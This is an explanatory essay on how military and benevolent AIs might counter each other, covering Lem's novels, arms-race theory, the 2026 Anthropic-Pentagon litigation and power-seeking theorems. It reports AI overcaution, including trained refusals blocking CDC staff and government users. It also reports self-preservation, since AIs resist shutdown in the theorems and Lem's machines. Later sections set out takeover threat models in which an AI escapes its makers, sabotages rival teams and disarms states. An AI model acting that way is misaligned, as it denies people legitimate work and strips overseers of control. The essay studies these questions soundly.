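# Military AI against benevolent AI: how rival systems could counter one another, and whether the rivalry would be stable

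## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

A military AI is an artificial-intelligence system that armed forces build, buy or direct to gain an advantage over an opponent. A benevolent AI is one whose makers or operators intend it to serve people in general. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm, have considered what would happen if the two came into conflict: which would win, how, and whether a lasting rivalry could be stable. No contest between two highly capable AIs has taken place, so what people know comes from a fair amount of argument, some of which first appeared in a detective novel, and from smaller events, experiments and the theory of arms races between states.

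Suppose a defence ministry pays for a company's AI, the kind offices use to write reports and software, to sift intelligence. During a war, the ministry asks it to pick targets across an enemy city, with no officer checking the list. The AI refuses because its developer trained it to refuse such work, and the developer stands by the refusal. Meanwhile, another copy of the same AI guards the computer networks of the city's hospitals and power stations and keeps the ministry's hackers out. So the ministry turns to a larger AI, meaning one with more computing power used to train it, run it or run more copies of it.

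The company's system is a civilian AI, meaning one developed and run outside the armed forces. A civilian AI can have any goal, from scheduling hospital operations to tailoring a casino's offers to the customers who lose the most. A military AI may be unarmed, such as one that plans an army's fuel deliveries.

### What it means to circumvent an AI

Circumventing an AI means achieving a goal that the AI refuses to pursue or blocks. The ministry could replace the AI, work around it or disable it, and these options differ greatly in how much technology they require.

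Replacing it means cancelling the contract and finding another system that will do the job. If a willing supplier exists, militaries can do this today with a purchasing office and some months of disruption. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that a judge's ruling of August 2026, in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, left the military free to choose another provider. But changing suppliers deals only with the refusal and leaves the copy that guards the hospitals in place.

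Working round the AI means leaving it in place and taking a path that it does not control. Officers can draw up the target list by hand, as staffs did before they had software for it. A missile can disable a power station without anyone touching its computers. These methods need no advanced AI, but they tend to be slow or crude, and a larger AI would help mainly by making them faster. The ministry can also hide the purpose of the work so that the AI helps without recognising it. Success then depends on how well one side can detect the other's deception, so the abilities of the two systems could matter a lot.

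Disabling the AI can be the ministry's easiest option or its hardest, depending on where the AI runs and who defends it. If it runs in one data centre within the ministry's legal jurisdiction, an order to the operator may be enough. If copies run in several countries, with people and programs ready to repair them, the ministry would need either a lot of physical force or an AI able to defeat the defenders' AI. No one has yet seen such a contest. Cancelling a contract shows that a ministry can do without one supplier, but not whether it could disable a well-defended AI.

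### Where the idea comes from

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined two rival military machines in his 1959 novel *The Investigation*, where a character digresses on the nuclear arms race. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a 2018 book chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, introduced the digression to AI-safety readers by quoting it at length.

Lem's character reasons that weapons improve until they reach a limit, after which only the command staff's judgement is left to improve. Since nobody can improve the human brain, each side builds a strategic computer. As in chess, a machine that calculates ten moves ahead beats one that calculates eight or nine, and looking further ahead takes a bigger machine. A bigger machine also needs more data about the society it defends, and it begins to direct that society, demanding more of a certain kind of steel and loans to pay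 for it. Parliament loses its say because the other side could pull ahead during a debate over the loans. When the race reaches its next stage, each machine first demands its own enlargement, and people around the world end up as pawns in the contest.

The argument is weakest on delay. Parliament has to give way only if a rival can gain something decisive while the members are talking, and the character offers no reason to think so apart from the comparison with chess. Much of the later debate about AI and war is over whether there is a better reason.

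In *Golem XIV*, whose first part appeared in 1973 and the whole in 1981, Lem wrote a story much closer to the ministry and its reluctant AI. The Pentagon sets out to build a machine strategist that will guarantee American supremacy. It has no reports of a Soviet equivalent, which it takes as a sign of Soviet secrecy. The builders give the machines something like instincts to obey the President and serve the national interest, on the theory that a mind can revise what it has learned but not its urges. The theory fails. GOLEM XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and the military scraps it. Its successor, GOLEM XIV, tells the staff that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world, and does not change its position when threatened with dismantling. The programme's managers then place their hopes in a more powerful machine, HONEST ANNIE,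 which stops answering anybody. Someone in the Pentagon orders troops to take both machines apart, but the armed guards will not let them in. By then the Pentagon has spent $276 billion on what the narrator calls a set of luminal philosophers (the machines compute with light), and it lends the pair to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in perpetuity.

The military in the story tries replacement, then a larger system, then demolition, which fails because of the guards, not the machines. GOLEM XIV refuses out of indifference, not goodwill toward humanity. The *Golem XIV* page on lem.pl, the official Lem site, reproduces the fictional instructions for visitors, which warn that the machine has neither personality nor character as humans understand them. An AI that refuses a military order may have good goals or goals unrelated to people, and the refusal alone does not show which.

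Lem invented the premise that a clever enough strategist loses interest in war, and many people in AI safety would reject it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that an AI's capability and its goals can vary independently, so a brilliant strategist might stay interested in war. Turchin and Denkenberger go further, arguing that even an AI with good goals would tend to seek the means of defeating its rivals, a tendency they call its militarization drive.

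Turchin and Denkenberger also updated Lem's picture. In 2018 they observed that the race to build AI was mostly between companies and universities, with governments in support. They attributed this partly to the decline of planned economies and partly to the long periods when AI was out of fashion. In their account, militaries rarely pay for fundamental research but have often taken up promising work and sped it up with money and people, as happened with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. A present-day version of the story therefore starts with a ministry as a company's customer. Turchin and Denkenberger also take military AI to include much more than armed drones. They say an advanced system would probably include war planning, control of all of a country's forces, nuclear early warning, weapons design, and cyberweapons that could turn off an adversary's AI, and that some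 of these functions already exist.

### Arms races, and the price of defence

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds strength because the other does. Similarly, when the front row stands up at a football match, everyone behind has to stand too, and no one gets a better view than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that applies this reasoning to a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it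 never mentions the option of neither side building.

Such reasoning reflects the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Jervis contrasts it with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States seldom have such harmless defences. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. An AI that protects hospital networks by repairing faults and refusing entry poses little threat to others, much like window bars. If it protects them by breaking into the computers of likely attackers, it has abilities that could also be used for aggression, as the navy did.

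How bad the dilemma gets depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to withstand a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a thief's cheap bolt cutter opens every bicycle lock except the most expensive, the balance favours the thief. Jervis measures the balance by asking whether a state needs more or less than one dollar of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

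The cost of offsetting a dollar of attack determines whether an arms race dies down or keeps escalating. Suppose that 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack and that each side treats the other's additions as a threat. If one side adds $100 million, the other answers with $50 million and the first responds with $25 million. The additions keep shrinking, so the total levels off near $200 million. If offsetting a dollar of attack costs $1.20 instead, the replies grow to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and the arithmetic sets no limit. These figures are only an illustration, but the shrinking series fits Jervis's claim that rivals can settle into a stable equilibrium when defence has the advantage.

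Jervis separates this from the question of whether a side, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, even a government that wants peace has a motive to attack once it thinks war is coming. He compares this situation to that of a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon. Two rivals could have cheap defences and still face this danger in a crisis, or the reverse, though he notes that the two conditions often go together.

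Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and their beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914 most European governments expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked first, so they felt pushed to move quickly. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory. Anyone who assumes a particular balance when arguing about AI and war risks the same mistake.

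### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The faster this happens, the less time people have to adjust. Writers call a quick takeoff fast or hard and a gradual one slow or soft. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) illustrates a hard takeoff with a fictional android, Tóngzhì, that works with its human creators to redesign itself in repeated cycles and soon outgrows its body. The speed of a takeoff is separate from the AI's goals, and Bess deliberately made Tóngzhì neither malicious nor a saviour.

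In a contest between AIs, whether a takeoff counts as fast also depends on how far behind the next project is. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a thousand teams whose successes fall at random within one year, and estimate that the typical gap between the first and the second would be around eight hours. On those numbers, a takeoff lasting a month would be slow, because dozens of rivals would have begun their own before the first had finished. They concede that most real AI teams were working on narrow systems, built for single tasks, so there are fewer real contenders and the gaps are longer.

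If one project gets far enough ahead of the rest, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, adds that what counts as such a lead depends on the period, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also treats domination as a much higher bar than destruction. A state with enough nuclear weapons can wreck the world without being able to rule it. The ministry with its larger AI needs far less than either capability to overwhelm one civilian system and win one war, and it could do both while other states and AIs remained able to resist it.

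### Whose AI is the benevolent one

"Benevolent" is usually the maker's own description of a system. It can be false because the maker is lying, or because training produced something other than what the maker wanted. Perhaps more often, the people involved are sincere but disagree. The ministry may believe that its target list would have ended the war a month sooner and saved more lives than it took. The developer may believe that a list no officer has checked will kill bystanders. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports a similar dispute in the United States, in which Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives.

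The phrase "people in general" excludes military AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a military AI always aims at part of humanity, so even one that served its own citizens faithfully would not fit the description. But the civilian AI in the example is guarding the power stations of a country at war, and if that country started the war, the AI is also shielding an aggressor. An AI can be trying to serve everyone and still help one side much more in a particular fight.

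Even two benevolent AIs might not get along. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if their goals matched, one could switch itself off, and that if their goals were merely compatible, the two might merge or cooperate. Each would first have to establish that the other was telling the truth about its goals. They could show each other their source code, but an AI could fake its code, and if the proof failed, each would have reason to prepare for the other to be hostile. States have faced a similar problem for centuries. As Jervis observes, a government that means well today cannot bind itself and its successors to go on meaning well, so its neighbours arm in case a later government is hostile.

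## When a military is refused by a civilian AI

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company, according to Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). This is the mildest form of the scenario, because the dispute was conducted by lawyers, officials and executives, without any AI taking part.

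### Where a refusal can sit

A supplier can write a refusal into its terms of use or train it into the model. Under terms of use, the customer agrees not to do certain things, and the supplier can cancel the contract or sue if it discovers a violation. Training changes how the model responds, so the model may decline a request that the contract allows.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude. The commercial version has software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a much weaker form that gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The terms for the Pentagon were also looser. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign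 intelligence, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

The refusal at the centre of the dispute was a clause in a contract. If an officer had ignored it, Claude might still have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would probably never have known.

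Trained refusals operate without human oversight, so they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts, presumably because questions about deadly diseases look alarming out of context. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work. Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

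A new contract can remove a term of use in an afternoon, but removing a trained refusal means changing the model. Only the supplier's engineers, or someone else who has the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), can do that.

### Negotiating and changing supplier

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he also worried that AI can use information about Americans in ways lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing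 rules.

Michael had a practical complaint. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But a defence official could reasonably object to depending on even one phone call during an attack.

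At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said many other vendors had never raised them. Two days later Amodei publicly refused. During the talks he had offered several times to help move the Pentagon to another supplier.

The Pentagon had a replacement within hours of the break. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) summed up the week as OpenAI in and Anthropic out. In January, Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use". OpenAI's deal reportedly also included an agreed "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was describing a competitor on the day he lost a customer, so his word alone does not settle how effective the layer is.

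### Legal pressure

A military that wants a particular AI can also try to coerce the supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms and made two threats that are hard to reconcile: to designate the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Claude as essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

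Compelling Anthropic would have suited a military that mainly wanted to keep using Claude. The bans were in the contract, so an order to supply the model without them would have been enough. Compulsion would work less well if the refusal were trained into the model, because the government would need Anthropic's engineers to retrain it competently against their employer's wishes.

The administration chose to exclude Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's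 lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

The two formal designations were narrower. Hegseth based one on a law that Congress passed after worrying in 2010 about sabotage of defence computer systems. The law covers systems used for intelligence, command or weapons, and defines the danger as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said in court that this designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a national-security system.

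The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law refers to a risk from "any person", which less clearly requires the risk to come from an enemy. Anthropic challenged this designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and challenged the first designation in Lin's court in San Francisco.

### The two rulings

Michael had written the government's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in). Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and that the model does not change by itself. It said that an update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before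 approving it.

The government did not contest any of this. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The officials' behaviour weakened their case. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential a few days before he declared it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports that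 Lin cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, as Popular AI had reported.

The undisputed facts in her ruling show that a developer cannot withdraw an AI from a war once the armed forces hold a copy on systems the developer cannot reach. If the developer wants that copy to refuse certain orders, it has to build in the refusal before delivery.

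The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract barred Claude from a current overseas operation. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not punished Anthropic for its views on regulation. Both judges also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

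Lin had mostly asked whether the company might become a saboteur. The majority also worried about the model. In a passage that Reuters quoted, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A trained refusal at the wrong moment would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended harm.

The worry is reasonable, because soldiers who rely on an AI to plan their route out of an ambush need it to finish the job. But it applies to any model with trained refusals, whoever makes it, and an agreement on "all lawful uses" would not by itself remove the refusals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which is equally true of the models that replaced it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of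 Activities* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faulted the majority's reading, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

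On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

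For the moment, then, the government-wide ban and the boycott order have fallen, while the exclusion from Pentagon systems stands.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The military's argument is about democracy as much as war. Voters choose a president, the president appoints a defence secretary, and Congress and the courts limit both, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The D.C. Circuit majority made the same point more calmly, writing that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) added that the Pentagon buys access to AI without controlling it, so a company's shifting policies can limit what the country's forces do.

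Few people would want a company to approve or veto individual strikes, and a firm with worse judgement than Anthropic's could use the same power to obstruct a war of self-defence. A supplier may also know much less than commanders about what is at stake in an operation.

In his public refusal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations. He also boasted of how much the military already relied on Claude, listing intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. He argued that a company may decide what it sells without taking over the military's decisions, and that a customer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere.

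The comparison is weaker if the police have no other way through the door. If only one company could supply an AI that a country needed to survive, its terms of sale would start to work like a veto. So the quality of the substitutes matters to the argument about democracy as well as the practical one.

The meaning of "all lawful uses" also depends on current law. If Congress has not considered what AI makes possible, a use can be lawful because legislators have never voted on it. The executive then decides alone, though it is at least elected. Legislation could settle which uses are allowed with more authority than Hegseth or Amodei has, and it would bind every supplier.

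### What a substitute costs

A military loses little capability when it switches to another leading AI company. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its general index of AI performance and an OpenAI model second, but Anthropic's lead was small and probably temporary.

If every leading company refused, the military could turn to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It could run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. It could also train away unwanted refusals, using far less computing power than it takes to build a model from scratch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use, and the best American open-weight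 model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), estimated the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months.

Six months is probably the more realistic figure for the Pentagon, because officials who feared hidden backdoors in a San Francisco company's model are unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network.

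How much a six-month lag matters depends on the task. An older model can sort through phone records or intercepted messages about as well as it could when it was new, and a government that wants mass surveillance may not need anything better. The lag matters more for breaking into a network that a newer AI defends, because the military's system has to outdo that AI. So the lag protects people least against mass surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

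Benchmarks also leave out most of the work of replacing a supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for classified projects. It was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, which is why it was the first to have this quarrel, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI, said in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. After the break, the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. The military still depended on Anthropic's tools when it denounced the company on a Friday evening. Duffy noted in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of those tools within hours of the break.

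Some customers replaced Claude faster. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But trade associations told Lin's court that partnerships had been frozen and that companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The difference probably depends on how deeply each customer had built Claude into its work.

Training its own model would free a military from every supplier's terms, but it would be the slowest and most expensive option. The military would need data centres, chips and several hundred people whom AI companies already pay extremely well. Turchin and Denkenberger observed that armed forces have seldom paid for fundamental research of this kind. The people a defence ministry hired might also refuse the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit,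 and Lin cited another from 38 people who work in AI.

### Does refusal only select for less scrupulous systems?

Suppose a company with strict limits turns a military down, and the military buys from a company with looser ones. The work goes ahead with a less restrained system, and the careful company loses its influence over how the armed forces use AI. If this happens every time, refusal only removes careful suppliers from the military market.

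The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Hegseth's January order required companies to accept "any lawful use" to do business with the military, a competitor had a deal within hours of the break, and the military lost little capability by switching. Anthropic may also have been unusually willing to tell the Pentagon about its models' weaknesses, since Amodei's emails described where they failed. A supplier that wanted to avoid Anthropic's fate would have a reason not to disclose such weaknesses.

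But the argument assumes that the military can replace a supplier quickly and quietly, and it could do neither. Removing Claude was months of work. A refusal that delays a harmful use by six months could delay it for most of a war, or give a legislature enough time to act. A refusal could also delay something that would have saved lives, so whether the delay is good depends on whether the refusal was right.

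The publicity from the refusal may matter more than the delay. The refusal brought the contract's wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons before two federal courts, and former defence officials, retired officers and 149 former judges sided with Anthropic. Without it, that wording would have been one clause among many in a contract that hardly anyone read. Anthropic's competitors now negotiate with customers, staff and journalists who know about the two bans. OpenAI's safety layer, however effective it is, suggests that even Anthropic's replacement felt it needed a safeguard it could cite, though nobody outside the negotiations can say whether OpenAI would have asked for it anyway.

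The military also still wanted Anthropic's product. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and the White House was discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April. A supplier with the best model can refuse many requests and remain hard to ignore, while one with the fifth-best model would lose the contract.

The argument is much stronger if a government can punish refusal heavily enough to deter others. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, which by that estimate is at least ten times the value of the contract. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published in Law360, suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the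 designation requires. Under Lin's ruling, an AI company that refuses the Pentagon risks losing one customer, which a successful firm can survive. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the company also risks losing its place in other contractors' defence work, and fewer companies will accept that risk for the sake of two contract clauses.

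## Why an AI built for good ends might arm itself

People did all the fighting over Claude in 2026. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a far more capable AI would have its own reasons to prepare for a fight, even if its makers gave it good goals and the training worked. Their argument for this militarization drive has four premises:

1. The AI's goals cover the whole Earth or have no limit in space or time. Protecting everyone alive would be one example.
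2. Other people, states or AIs want things that conflict with those goals, and they can get in the way.
3. To reach its goals, the AI must defeat these rivals or bargain with them from a position of strength.
4. It needs arms to do either.

They conclude that the AI will arm itself, whether its goals are good or bad. They define arms broadly, as anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so a program that wipes a competitor's hard drives would count. They expect a benevolent AI to prefer harmless methods. But if its success were in doubt, it might calculate that an extremely good result was worth some deaths. An AI short of time might also choose a brutal plan because a gentler one takes longer to work out.

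### Whether good goals call for power

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same few things, including survival, resources and the preservation of their goals. An AI built to cure malaria has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it fears death, because it cannot cure malaria while it is off. Nick Bostrom later called this tendency instrumental convergence.

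Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the idea into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions. The AI assigns a value to each state that a region could be in, and it chooses the plan that makes the total as large as possible:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Suppose people live in one region, and the difference between its best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the AI. Let u be the highest total value the AI can reach elsewhere without taking anything from that region. If taking the region's resources yields at least as many resources as it uses and raises the total elsewhere above u + Δ, every optimal plan takes them. For example, if Δ is 10 points and the resources would add 12 points elsewhere, the AI takes them, but if they would add only 8, the theorem doesn't settle whether it does. If the AI is indifferent to the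 region, Δ is zero, so any gain elsewhere is enough.

The model supports the claim that an AI can have a reason to take things from people it has nothing against. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because it is about resources and accounts for opponents only by assuming that the AI can also predict what will happen in their regions.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model leaves out the designers, who have to choose how much each region matters. If they give the people's region a high value, the same theorems imply that the AI would move resources into it. Designers could also cap the value of any gain, make the AI averse to risk, or forbid certain acts. Neither Thorstad nor the theorems show how hard it would be to build these measures into a real system.

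*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a second objection. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might not pursue power that would be useful to it, or might pursue some power without trying to take control of humanity. An AI that cares about people has more reasons than most AIs to limit the power it seeks.

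This is a good reply to the idea that a benevolent AI would seize power to do more good, but it is weaker against the defensive version of the argument. The honest bank customer does not expect someone else to rob the bank tomorrow and use the money to hurt the other customers. A benevolent AI might expect something like that from a rival, and its concern for people would then be a reason to arm.

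Other theorems are meant to show that AIs would resist shutdown in particular. Suppose that switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others within reach. If the values of the four outcomes are random, staying on is best three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021. Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. By the same counting, most AIs would choose to enter Dreamland. Either they really would, and the danger has an easy fix, or we can learn little from counting outcomes about what an AI will do.

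Defenders of convergence can still make a more modest claim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's view that randomly chosen desires bias an agent toward such choices but don't guarantee them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that AIs would seek power, but thinks it predicts little unless one knows the AI's goals. The idea predicts more for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so the size of an AI's lead may affect what it tries to do as well as what it can do.

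This argument concerns AIs with wide goals. An AI whose job is to keep one hospital's network running until December has no use for world power. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that their argument does not cover such systems, but they dismiss them as unlikely to have much effect on world events. That seems too quick, because the civilian AI that guards the hospitals and power stations in the opening example doesn't need to rule anything, yet it matters a great deal to the ministry.

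They also argue that an AI without military goals must adopt them temporarily or lose to one that has them, as civilians put on uniforms in wartime. This claim is about which AIs would win, and it could be true even if most AIs never sought power. But it applies only to a contest for domination, which an AI can lose or stay out of and still do its job.

An AI that acts only on human instructions would arm itself only if its owners wanted it to. Turchin and Denkenberger think they probably would, and that an AI perfectly aligned with its owners would serve their bid for domination. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states that put other things before power to lose influence to those that don't. They think this could end in catastrophe even if every AI did as its owners wished. Human direction therefore protects people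 much better from an AI's ambitions than from its owners'.

### The rivals

Turchin and Denkenberger list the rivals that an AI with wide goals would face, starting with its own makers. To keep them from switching it off, it would have to escape its confinement and block their attempts. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both may have a reason to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

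States come next because they hold most of the world's power, and an AI determined to control the world would have to take that power from them, including their nuclear weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI with a huge lead in strength might disarm a country without killing anyone, while one with a small lead would have to rely on more destructive weapons.

They consider other AI teams a more urgent problem than states, since a rival AI could be a harder opponent than an army. Stopping such an AI before it exists is much easier, by hacking the team's computers or frightening its researchers. The first AI would also need to prevent its own makers from starting a second copy with different goals. If rival AIs are already running, it would have to contend with them directly. Even its own successor could be a threat, because a stronger version that fails its tests may be able to resist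 shutdown. Other potential enemies, such as future AIs and aliens, may not exist.

The list includes nearly everyone who could get in the way, but many of them need not be enemies. A shipping company depends on dozens of port authorities, any of which could ruin its plans, so it pays their fees. Trade is often better than force because fighting destroys some of what the winner wanted. A benevolent AI also has less reason than most to treat its makers as enemies, unless it and its makers have come to disagree about what is good for people.

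The computer scientist Mark Waser has argued that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree only for cases where the AI gains more by trading than by taking resources by force. They think it is reasonable to expect this if the AI is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. Trade therefore gives people the least protection against an AI that is already far stronger than they are.

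That creates a difficulty for Turchin and Denkenberger, who expect the most destructive weapons where several AIs are close in strength. Such AIs would lose a lot by fighting one another, so trade should look attractive. But they could trade and still arm themselves. Countries that trade with each other also keep armies, partly to deter anyone from taking the goods without paying.

### Why military projects might get ahead

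According to Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI that revolts against its makers must both escape and improve itself, and these tasks interfere with each other. Escaping requires it to be small, quick and attentive to the outside world, while improving itself requires time, a larger program and attention to its own workings. An AI that cooperates with its owners doesn't need to escape. It also has fewer enemies, and people can help if its improvement stalls or the program stops running.

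They argue that armed forces, or people who think like them, are the owners most likely to help an AI gain power over the outside world. The first very powerful AI would therefore tend to come from a military project whose explicit goal is domination.

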